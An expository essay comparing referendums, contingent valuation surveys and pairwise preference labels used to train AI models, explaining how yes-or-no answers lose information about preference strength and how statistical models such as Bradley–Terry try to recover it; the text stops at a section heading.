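# What binary choice formats lose when people are asked about their values: referendums, surveys and preference labels for AI

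## Three settings that force a choice between two options

A binary choice format allows only two answers, such as yes or no, or A or B. Governments use it in referendums, economists use it in surveys that put a money value on public goods, and companies that build AI systems use it to collect the human judgements they train their models on. In each case, a person with a fairly complicated opinion has to give one of two answers. Political scientists, survey researchers, environmental economists and machine learning researchers have all had to ask how much of the opinion that answer captures, and whether statistics or a better question can recover the rest.

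In the United Kingdom's 2011 referendum, for example, voters had to answer yes or no on whether the alternative vote, in which they would rank candidates, should replace first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins. They voted no. Blake points out in *Beyond the binary* that people treated the result as a verdict on proportional representation, which was not on the ballot, although it established only that voters opposed the alternative vote.

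An economist who wants to value a public good without a market price can ask a single binary choice question, which is whether the respondent would support a policy at one stated cost. The cost varies randomly between respondents. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, work through a textbook case in which a project would buy marginal farmland and let it return to wetlands for migrating birds. One respondent might be asked "would you vote for this at a cost of $20?", and another might be asked the same question at $45. The researcher learns from each answer only whether that person values the project above or below the stated cost.

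The third setting is the training of AI models. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT wrote them in February 2025 from the same prompt. Poem A is in neat rhyming couplets, while Poem B is looser and has a joke about a three-second memory. An annotator, a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge AI responses, picks one of the two. The developer then stores a pairwise preference label, a record that this annotator judged one of two responses to the same prompt to be better.

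### What a full answer would contain

A respondent who could answer the wetlands question at any length might begin with yes, which gives the direction of her preference. She might add that the preference is weak, since at $20 she would hardly mind if the project failed, at about $23 she would be indifferent, and at $25 she would refuse. How strongly she prefers one option to the other is her preference intensity. She also finds it hard to compare birds with a neighbour's livelihood, and being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equal. She would rather the money went to cleaning up the river, which was not an option. She said yes for the flood protection, and the birds don't interest her.

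A full answer would also include whether the respondent's choice depended on the survey's wording, which she could not report herself. She might have said no if the survey had described the land as "marsh" instead of "wetlands", but she saw only one wording, so she cannot know. The dependence shows up only when other respondents see a different wording.

A tick beside "yes" in a survey records which side a person chose and nothing else, and the same is true of a referendum vote or a preference label. Blake lists what a vote to leave the European Union in 2016 left open: whether to stay in the single market, which legal route to take, and whether the break should be "hard" or "soft". If one annotator chooses poem A because it rhymes and another chooses it because the memory joke in poem B is stale, their labels are identical. A statistician can sometimes estimate from a large number of answers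 how strongly people feel, but those answers contain no trace of an option that no one offered.

### At most one bit

Information theory gives a way to count what gets through. One bit is the information in an answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. In the course of a study of AI training runs, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that a choice among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, and never more than the entropy of the choice, a measure of how hard the choice is to predict. With two candidates the ceiling is one bit. If a share p of people answer yes, and the person asking knows nothing else about them, the entropy is

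H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which reaches one bit at p = ½ and falls towards zero as the answer becomes a foregone conclusion.

In the wetlands data, 91% of respondents accept a cost of $5, so each answer carries about 0.44 bits. At $50, only 2% accept, and each answer carries about 0.14 bits. The logistic curve that Whitehead and colleagues fit to the data reaches 50% acceptance at $20, and near that price each answer carries close to one bit. A researcher who already knows respondents' income or politics learns even less from their answers, because she could have guessed more of them correctly.

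In the extreme case, a forced choice produces the same answer every time. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six language models a published survey on water quality and asked each to advise a household on how to vote at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. In the first round of votes, for a household earning $75,000 a year, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 trials, whatever the tax. Because the answers never varied, they gave no estimate of value. Yet in an earlier round, which asked for the highest acceptable tax and assumed a somewhat richer household, the same model's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Alexander and Kling allow that a bias towards yes, tied to the wording or the order of the options, may have kept the votes from changing with the tax.

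The ceiling applies to each answer, so larger tasks need many answers. Ranking five responses means identifying one of 120 possible orders, which takes 6.9 bits and therefore at least seven comparisons. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this reasoning to bound the number of labels needed for training. When a developer draws pairs at random, the number of comparisons needed to rank K responses grows in proportion to K² log K. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers can reduce that to K log K, but only if the answers come back immediately and do not contradict one another. Human annotators working through a batch meet neither condition.

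A vote can carry more information when the ballot offers more options. Blake's alternative ballot for 2016 has five, from further integration to leaving without joining the European Economic Area, so a vote on it could carry up to 2.3 bits. But the number of bits doesn't measure how valuable the information is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* itself warns that one bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

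### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information shows only which option a person prefers, while cardinal information shows how much more they value it. Suppose three people could each rate two options from 0 to 100.

| Person | Value of A | Value of B | Difference (A − B) | Binary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52 | 50 | +2 | A |
| Ben | 61 | 58 | +3 | A |
| Chloe | 10 | 90 | −80 | B |

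The last column contains all the ordinal information, and A wins there by two to one, but B has the higher average value, 66 to A's 41. If Chloe's values were 49 and 50 instead, the last column would be the same, but A would have the higher average. These averages assume that a point means the same thing to all three people, and questioning any one of them, however thoroughly, cannot establish that.

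How strongly someone prefers one result to another matters even when only one person's values are at stake. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the good result is worth 100, the catastrophe is worth 0, and the risky action goes well nine times in ten, so its expected value is 90. The system should play safe for someone who values the mediocre result at 95 and take the risk for someone who values it at 40. Both people rank the three results in the same order, so they would give the same answers to every pairwise question about those results. Kaufmann and colleagues add that knowing the strength of preferences makes some questions unnecessary. If a person strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers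 A to B, she must prefer B to C.

People may not have such numbers in mind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, such as not being circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). Lambert argues that annotators meet essentially none of these conditions. He says their preferences drift while they work, shift with the framing, can become circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that a single number has to combine. If he is right, the numbers in the table are a modelling device, and asking people for them may partly create them. But the ordinal column has the same weakness, because a drifting preference can change a binary answer as easily as a rating.

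### From a label to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. It is appealing when intuitions are, in a phrase quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate."

The process starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation. The model writes two responses to a prompt, an annotator marks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt with the preferred and rejected responses. The developer then uses a large set of these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each response a numerical score. Training adjusts the scores so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response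 depends on the gap between the two scores. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a common variant, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels.

Annotators often provide more information than the training uses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which ran from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. An answer on this scale can carry up to three bits. The developers reduced each answer to A or B before training the reward model, and Lambert's lecture reports that almost everyone does the same.

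The last step of the pipeline nevertheless depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the idealised case, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how hard the developer pushes towards high scores (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). If two responses' scores differ by 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one against the other by 2.7 when β is 2, and by 148 when β is 10. Each label recorded only which response was preferred, and the statistical model estimated the size of the gap, so any error in that estimate directly affects how the finished system behaves.

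### How far developers still rely on pairwise labels

Pairwise labels are no longer central to this kind of training. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers now reward models directly for passing the check. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes training on these rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning. RLHF comes later, in a separate stage meant to improve instruction following, robustness and overall interaction quality.

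*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies pairwise preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. A rubric is a list of stated criteria for scoring a response. Rubrics can also be learned from pairwise preferences. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to score responses by them, and both are rewarded for reproducing the choices in a set of pairwise labels. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which argues for rubrics, acknowledges that most reinforcement learning for general-purpose models still uses reward models that output a single score.

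Written principles have also taken over part of the role of preference labels. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the later stages of training aim to make the model behave in line with a constitution, a document that sets out the values it should have. The card also lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of the crowd workers who help to improve the models, but does not indicate how much weight their choices carry.

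AI models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) draws on human preference datasets for its RLHF stage, but during training an AI judge compares every pair of responses that the model gives to a prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) took its prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but left the human labels out of training, and used an existing open reward model to supply every score. Cost explains a good deal of this shift. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at around $500,000 and observes that many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting any. He also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows their balance of human and AI labels. The evidence on current practice therefore comes mostly from developers who publish their methods, which may not be typical.

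### Deciding and measuring

A referendum has to produce a decision. The United Kingdom's 2011 referendum would lead the country either to change its voting system or to keep it, and a ballot that allowed finer answers would still have needed a rule to turn them into one outcome. Survey answers and preference labels are meant to measure something, and nobody has to act on any single one. An economist running a survey can try another price on the next respondent, add a follow-up question or report a range. Failing to record how strongly people feel therefore leaves a gap in survey data, but in a vote it may be deliberate, because giving a mild yes and a passionate no the same weight treats the two citizens as equals.

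In practice the two purposes overlap. Blake judges referendums as measurements, by how much politicians can learn from them about what the public wants, and by that standard the 2016 vote did badly. Conversely, economists word their surveys as referendums, because respondents who believe that the vote will count have a reason to answer truthfully.

Preference labels are the most awkward of the three settings. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat conflicting labels as noisy measurements of one shared truth. This is often reasonable for questions of fact or grammar. But when annotators disagree because their values differ, fitting a single reward model decides whose view prevails, so training becomes a collective decision. For example, when annotators choose between two answers to a question about abortion, the developer records their choices as measurements, and the trained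 model then gives much the same kind of answer to everyone who asks.

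## Why one choice does not show how strongly it is felt

Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal that would leave 60 of them better off by 1 unit of welfare each and the other 40 worse off by 10 units each. If everyone votes in their own interest, the proposal passes by 60 to 40. The majority gains 60 units, the minority loses 400, and total welfare falls by 340. If the minority had stood to lose only 1 unit each, the vote would still have been 60 to 40, but total welfare would have risen by 20.

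If a proposal passes by 60 to 40, it lowers total welfare when the average opponent loses more than 1.5 times what the average supporter gains. At 51 to 49 the threshold is only 1.04, and at 90 to 10 it is 9. A large majority is therefore fairly good evidence that a proposal raises total welfare, unless its opponents feel far more strongly than its supporters, but a narrow majority is very weak evidence.

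### The intensity problem in democratic theory

Political scientists call this the intensity problem, and the standard discussion is in Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Dahl considered a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a minority almost as large that strongly prefers another. He thought that even people who normally accept majority rule might find it intolerable in such a case, and that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation."

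Kendall and Carey's *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968) quotes that passage and illustrates the problem with two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four have only mild preferences among bridge, a film, chamber music on the radio and conversation. The fourth, Mr Smith, is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working, and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists find this case easy and would let Mr Smith have his way, even if the other three agree on something else, because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

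Theorists dispute whether the same holds for a country. Henry Mayo, in a 1960 book on democratic theory, held that a lukewarm majority of one should overrule a passionate minority. Kendall and Carey complain that neither he nor Dahl gave an ethical reason. Mayo thought the case would hardly ever arise, and Dahl appealed to stability. Kendall and Carey also reject the idea that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, but they worry that a system that ignores such preferences becomes unstable and loses people's willing cooperation. The 40 losers should therefore concern even someone who refuses to add up welfare, because people who keep losing 10 units at a time may stop accepting the result.

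Unlike a government, the dinner guests know Mr Smith and can see that he is tired. If a government promised to give way to whoever cared most, people who cared a little would have a reason to claim that they cared a lot. Kendall and Carey doubted that polls asking how strongly people agree measure intensity in a way that a political system could use. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on Dahl's book, quotes him as concluding that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules." According to the notes, he thought that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate solved it.

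### How intense minorities win anyway

The simplest way for voters to show that they care a lot is to turn up. In the example, the proposal fails if all 40 opponents vote and fewer than 40 of the 60 supporters do. But turnout is a crude measure of intensity. A person who would lose 10 units and a person who would lose 1,000 each add one vote, and someone with two jobs may stay at home despite caring a great deal.

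People can show how strongly they feel more precisely through donations, campaign work and protest than through a single vote. Hill (2022) argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that even politicians who only want votes can learn from these activities when to side with a minority. Someone who cares intensely about an issue will probably choose a candidate because of it, while someone who cares mildly may well decide on other grounds. A candidate can therefore gain more by pleasing a few intense voters than by pleasing a larger number of mild ones.

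*A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) models an election with two candidates and three voters, two of whom want a policy that the third opposes. Getting the policy she wants is worth 1 to a mild voter and, in Hill's numerical example, 6 to an intense one. Each voter has a one in four chance of being intense. The candidates know what each voter wants but not how strongly, and they do best to side with the opponent if they believe she cares more than the other two combined. Before the candidates choose their policies, each voter can spend resources on political action.

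A mild opponent who pretended to be intense would get her way whenever both of the others were mild. Both are mild with probability 0.75², or 0.5625, so pretending is worth 0.5625 to her, and an action with an equal burden is just enough to deter her. The same chance is worth 3.375 to an intense opponent, who would still gain 2.81 after taking the action. The candidates can then treat the action as proof of intensity.

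In this example, however, political action uses up three quarters of the benefit of showing who cares most. The opponent prevails about 14% of the time, when she is intense and the other two voters are mild. Each time, she gains 6 and they lose 2 between them, so the expected benefit is 0.56 per election. But every intense voter takes political action, including those in the majority, and this lowers expected welfare by 0.42. Hill finds that total welfare is higher than without political action only if intense voters care more than five times as much as mild ones. The majority is worse off whether or not they do.

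Hill's chapter *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* applies the theory to two American cases. In the early 2000s, majorities supported federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, yet federal policy stayed restrictive for most of the decade. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, large majorities supported new firearms regulation, but Congress passed none. Hill concludes that opponents of regulation appear to have shown how strongly they felt through political action that took time, effort or money.

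Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023), reviewing *Frustrated Majorities*, accept the logic of the model but ask whether anyone could measure intensity beforehand and predict which majorities will lose. Hill replies that politicians stay with the majority when the minority is too small or not intense enough, and the chapter *Model Extensions* finds that size and intensity matter in combination. This narrows the theory but does not provide the measurement the reviewers asked for. Matsusaka (2025) offers a rival explanation, that legislators mostly follow their own ideology, whatever their constituents want. A legislator who opposed gun control on principle would have voted against it even if no constituents had written in. Hill's cases fit both explanations, so they are weaker support for the theory than the model is. The model shows that an intense minority could win this way, but the cases do not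 establish how often that happens.

Political action is also a distorted measure of intensity, because the same donation is a larger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Goidel, Davis and Gåddie ask what to conclude about people who cannot afford to donate at all. In a large electorate, each member of an intense group is also tempted to leave the work to the others. Hill's model avoids this problem only by assuming that candidates regard a group as intense if every member acts and as mild if even one does not. A referendum has no candidates to respond to such signals. People who care intensely can turn out, persuade others or press the government after the vote, but the count does not measure how much they care.

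### Why annotators have no such routes

An annotator labelling AI responses cannot give more weight to the comparisons she cares about most. The developer chooses the prompts, and each comparison produces one label. If she thinks a wrong drug dose matters more than ten clumsy sentences, she cannot give up her say on the sentences to get more say on the dose. Her label counts the same however long she spends on it and however strongly she feels, and developers usually discard any rating of how strong a preference is before training.

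A developer can collect extra prompts about medicine or give the medical labels more weight. But the labels don't show how much medicine matters, so the developer has to decide that.

### A theorem about one person's preferences

The same problem can arise even when people agree with one another, with prompts taking the place of the referendum's voters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of a developer choosing between two language models. Model A avoids a critical error in answering a medical question, while model B is better on two matters of style. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, so A is ahead by 100 to 0.4.

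Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers any training method that uses only ordinal information, meaning which response is preferred but not by how much. It treats a language model as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The developer's preference between whole models satisfies a few standard consistency axioms and implies a preference between responses to each prompt. An algorithm takes any number of pairwise preference labels and picks one model from the feasible set, which contains the models it could produce. The theorem shows that no algorithm picks the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

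The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. They would give identical labels, so any algorithm would return the same model to both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more labels would not help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

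The theorem rules out an algorithm that is always right, but it gives no estimate of how often an algorithm will be wrong or how bad its mistakes will be. Halpern and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether comparisons contain enough cardinal information to choose a response with high welfare. The theorem depends on a trade-off, because if one feasible model were best on every prompt, ordinal labels could identify it. It also assumes that the labels record preferences without error, so it does not rule out learning something about how strongly people feel from how often they contradict themselves.

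The proof relies on each question being about a single prompt. A binary choice question could avoid this limit by asking the developer which of the two models she prefers overall. In the medical example, it could ask whether she would rather have the medical correction or both improvements in style. Such questions get harder as the models differ on more prompts. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that an annotator might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. They propose asking annotators how much money each improvement is worth instead.

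### Trade-offs in a training run

Whitfill and Slocum also looked for these trade-offs in practice. They trained a model by direct preference optimization and tracked its loss, a measure of how badly it fits a label, on 100 validation prompts. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it started. In the standard version of this method, that happens only if training has shifted the model towards the response the annotator rejected, relative to the one they preferred.

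This is good evidence that gains on some prompts can come with deterioration on others, and the labels contained no information about which prompts mattered more. It is weaker evidence that the deterioration was unavoidable. A larger model or different settings might have improved results on some of those prompts without worsening the rest, and part of the deterioration may be an ordinary failure to generalise from the training data. Some of the labels may also have been mistakes, in which case moving away from them was an improvement. A higher loss on a stored pair of responses also does not establish that the model's own answers became worse. Most importantly, the figure of 27% counts every prompt equally, however much it matters, which is the fault Whitfill and Slocum find in ordinal labels. If those prompts were all trivial, the developer might have been happy with the result.

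### Whether intensities can be compared between people

Calculating a loss of 340 units in the referendum assumes that a unit means the same thing for every voter. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparing utility between people has no scientific basis. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999) quotes him as writing, "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind." If Robbins was right, a ballot that leaves out intensity loses nothing measurable, because nobody could have added up the voters' intensities. According to Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice*, he also denied that anyone could measure even one person's utility.

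Many economists were persuaded, and from the 1940s, Sen recounts, they tried to judge social welfare using only each person's ranking of the options. They kept only the criterion that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. This cannot settle the referendum example, because 60 people gain and 40 lose. Sen observes that such rankings, without comparisons between people, are much like voting data.

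Kenneth Arrow then proved a limit on what rankings alone can do. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking. It must respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow's theorem, published in the early 1950s, shows that the only rules meeting these conditions make one person a dictator. Majority voting avoids this problem when there are just two options, because a single vote cannot contradict itself. But it still passes the proposal that causes a loss of 340 units, because it ignores how strongly people feel.

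John Harsanyi replied to the ordinalists in the 1950s by considering choices under risk. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The proof does not supply the weights, so someone still has to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position. He assumed that people with the same make-up and circumstances would feel much the same. Robbins could answer that two observers may imagine the same person differently, with no way to settle who is right.

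Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, replies that people often make judgements that need only a rough comparison between individuals, and develops a range of assumptions between no comparison and exact comparison. In the referendum, suppose that a winner's unit could be worth anywhere from a fifth of a loser's unit to five times as much. The winners' gain is then worth at most 300 of the losers' units, which is still less than the 400 units the losers lose. The conclusion fails only if a winner's unit is worth more than 6.7 of a loser's. If each loser had lost 2 units instead of 10, a ratio of just over 1.3 would have been enough to overturn it. Rough comparisons can therefore settle lopsided cases and leave close ones open, whereas someone who rejects all comparisons has to treat both as undecided.

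The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award credits him with showing how assumptions about comparability between people affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists. Arrow's result therefore comes partly from leaving intensity out, so it cannot by itself justify leaving intensity out. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that the ordinalist standard led economists to misread Arrow's theorem and left them without an accepted language for discussing intensity.

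Whitfill and Slocum's theorem avoids the dispute because it concerns only one person's preferences, which they take to be the developer's. It holds even if Robbins's doubts about measuring a single person's utility are justified, because the labels leave out only which of two models the developer prefers, and she could reveal that by choosing one. But a developer who pools the judgements of several annotators has to make comparisons between people. To put their annotators' stated values on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's figures by their standard deviation. This assumes that the annotators' preferences vary in strength by the same amount, so an annotator who cares more than the others has no more influence.

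## Estimating strength of preference from many yes-or-no answers

A single choice between two options does not show how strongly a person feels, but many choices may. Someone who picks tea over coffee on nine mornings out of ten probably has a stronger preference than someone who picks it on six. Economists and AI developers both rely on this idea, and they use the same curve to estimate how much more people value an option from how often they choose it.

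The method needs people to be slightly inconsistent. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value to a person, but a random error changes how valuable it seems each time she chooses, and she picks whichever seems better. The closer two options are in value, the more often the errors reverse her choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from this kind of setup by adding assumptions about the errors. One sufficient assumption is that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the result as the binary logit model, which economists also use to analyse survey answers about prices.

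### From a choice rate to a score

Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

which rearranges to

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If A wins 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap is zero if A wins half the time, 2.2 if it wins 90% of the time, and 4.6 if it wins 99% of the time.

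Developers do not work out these gaps pair by pair. They train a reward model to minimise a loss, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes out as the average over all labels of

−ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ is the score of the preferred response, r⁻ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic curve above. If the two scores are equal, the loss on a label is 0.69. It falls to 0.29 if the preferred response scores 1.1 higher, and rises to 1.39 if it scores 1.1 lower. Now suppose that four annotators label the same pair and three choose A. The average loss is lowest when A is ahead by exactly 1.1, because a wider gap would cost more on the one dissenting label than it saved on the other three. The disagreement is what tells the developer how big the gap is.

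*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences, and proves that only the differences matter. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The estimated gap also depends on how consistent the annotators are. If they started taking more care and A's share rose from 75% to 90%, the estimated gap would double from 1.1 to 2.2, although A would be no better.

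### From a choice rate to a price

In a survey about prices, the same curve produces an answer in dollars. Whitehead and colleagues fit it to the wetlands example, with 100 answers at each of ten prices, and get

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.80 − 0.14 × price))).

A respondent is equally likely to say yes or no when 2.80 − 0.14 × price equals zero, which happens at a price of 2.80 / 0.14, or $20. This is the estimate of willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for the project. At about $12, the curve predicts that 75% of respondents will say yes. The gap of 1.1 that corresponds to 75% is therefore worth about $8 here, the difference between the two prices.

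Economists can convert the gap into money because the survey varies the price. Both numbers in the equation depend on how consistently people answer, but their ratio does not. If respondents' errors were half as large, 2.80 would become 5.60 and 0.14 would become 0.28, but the estimate would still be $20. Preference labels for AI responses include nothing like a price, so a developer cannot cancel out annotators' inconsistency in this way.

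The $20 figure describes the group, however, not how strongly any one person feels, because each respondent answers only once, at one price. The same curve would appear if a thousand people had firm but different values spread around $20, or if they all valued the project at $20 and made errors when answering. Only repeated questions to the same people could distinguish these cases.

### When choice rates mislead

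Measuring a choice rate requires more than one answer to the same question, which AI developers seldom have. Kaufmann and colleagues note that annotators in large-scale RLHF typically see each comparison only once. A single label is a choice rate of 100%, for which the formula gives an infinite gap. In practice, the reward model estimates the missing rates from similar pairs. If annotators choose the shorter response in 75% of the pairs that differ mainly in length, the model can learn that brevity is worth about 1.1. But this works only if the model groups the right pairs together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the training objective only requires the reward model to rank pairs correctly. For a pair with one label, it can require little more. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap's final size depends on the labels for other pairs, the model's flexibility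 and when the developer stops training.

Even with thousands of labels for every pair, the method would work only if people's errors became rarer as the stakes rose. A choice rate measures how reliably people can tell which option is better, and that is often a poor guide to how much better it is. Suppose that two responses are identical except that one misspells "necessary", and two others are identical except that one recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. Almost every annotator chooses the correct spelling, and almost every annotator with medical training chooses the safe dose. The two corrections therefore get similarly large scores, although the second could save a life. The spelling correction could even get the higher score. If only 70% of annotators noticed the dangerous dose and the rest guessed, the safe response would win 85% of the time and lead by 1.7, while a spelling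 correction that won 99% of the time would lead by 4.6.

Strength of preference is also hard to estimate precisely when choices are nearly unanimous. With 100 labels and a choice rate of 75%, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23. At 99% it is about 1.0, and a developer would need roughly 1,900 labels to reduce it to 0.23. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop that can't tell which products its customers nearly bought, because they skip almost everything it recommends. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that when a reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error in estimating it from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward.

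The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. With logistic errors, the estimated gap for a response that wins 99.9% of the time is 6.3 times the gap for one that wins 75% of the time, but with normally distributed errors it is only 4.6 times as large. The two curves nearly agree in the middle and separate at the extremes, where there are few surprising answers to show which curve fits better. Careless mistakes also have a large effect at the extremes. If annotators click at random on 2% of comparisons, no response can win more than 99% of the time, and no estimated gap can exceed 4.6 on the logistic scale.

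A developer can test part of the model by checking whether the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, then under the model A should beat C 90% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can be circular when a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce a circular preference. Differences in taste between annotators also violate the model.

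### What happened in 120 real surveys

Economists have tested the method on real answers about prices. Whitehead and colleagues first used six methods to estimate willingness to pay from the wetlands data, and all six gave between $18 and $21. They then applied the same methods to 120 datasets from 51 journal articles published between 1990 and 2022. The average dataset had 433 respondents and seven prices, with about 71 people answering at each price.

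In 22% of the comparisons between prices, a larger share of people said yes at the higher price. This can happen even if everyone answers rationally, because different people see different prices. If 35% of the population would accept one price and 30% would accept a higher one, then with 71 people asked at each price, chance alone would reverse the order about a quarter of the time.

The simplest estimate, the one that gave $20 for the wetlands, was negative in 18% of the datasets. This happens when the fitted curve predicts that fewer than half of respondents would say yes at a price of zero. For example, if the curve starts at 40% and has a slope of 0.02 per dollar, the estimate is about −$20. Some people may dislike a policy, but the logistic curve assumes that they dislike it as intensely as its supporters like it, and the survey did not measure how much they would pay to stop it. A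 common correction cuts off the negative part of the curve, which in this example changes the estimate from −$20 to $26 using the same answers. Whitehead and colleagues, citing earlier work, object that the correction is statistically invalid because the remaining probabilities do not add up to one.

The other end of the curve makes the average hard to estimate when many people accept even the highest price, which economists call a fat tail. Only 2% of respondents did so in the wetlands example, but the average in the real surveys was 23%. Suppose the highest price was $100. Those 23% would add $23 to the average willingness to pay if they each valued the policy at exactly $100, and $69 if they each valued it at $300. They would give the same answers in both cases, so the estimate depends on how the researcher extends the curve above the highest price.

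The six methods handle these problems differently and give different results. Whitehead and colleagues also ran 52 tests comparing two groups, one of which was clearly expected to be willing to pay more, such as people offered a larger reduction in a health risk rather than a smaller one.

| Method | Treatment of the data | Average estimate | Tests significant at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
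| Turnbull | Counts each person at the lowest value consistent with the answers | 332 | 60% |
| Adjusted Kriström | Joins the observed shares with straight lines, then continues from the highest price down to zero at the slope of a line fitted to all the data | 533 | 73% |
| Logit mean | Allows negative values | Below 332 | 26% of those it could run |
| Truncated logit mean | Cuts off negative values | Over 1,000 | 37% |
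| Logit median | Uses the logarithm of the price | 465 | 35% |
| Linear model | Fits one straight line | Over 1,000 | 38% |

The averages mix currencies and decades, so only the differences between the rows are meaningful. Much of the variation comes from the datasets with negative estimates. In the other 99, the averages still differ by nearly a factor of two, from 332 to 617. Some estimates are also too imprecise to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Counting these and the negative estimates, Whitehead and colleagues judge 28% of the logit means unusable for policy analysis.

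The higher success rates of the first two methods do not prove that they are better. Both merge neighbouring prices when a larger share of people say yes at the higher price, and the Turnbull method ignores the shape of the tail, so their standard errors are small partly because they leave out some of the uncertainty. Whitehead and colleagues warn against relying on these methods alone. They also caution that their results do not settle whether such surveys are valid, and find that the problems are smaller in larger samples. The datasets come only from articles that published enough detail to reconstruct the answers, so the failure rates in other surveys could be higher or lower.

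An earlier simulation isolates the part of the problem that comes from the yes-or-no format. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* starts with a survey in which people picked the amount they would pay from a list. It then simulates 200 versions of a yes-or-no survey of the same people by assigning prices at random and working out how each person would have answered. The estimates varied widely depending only on who got which price, since people's values stayed the same and no one answered by mistake.

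An AI developer who fits only the Bradley–Terry model would not discover that another reasonable curve gives different gaps in strength of preference.

### Asking about a second price

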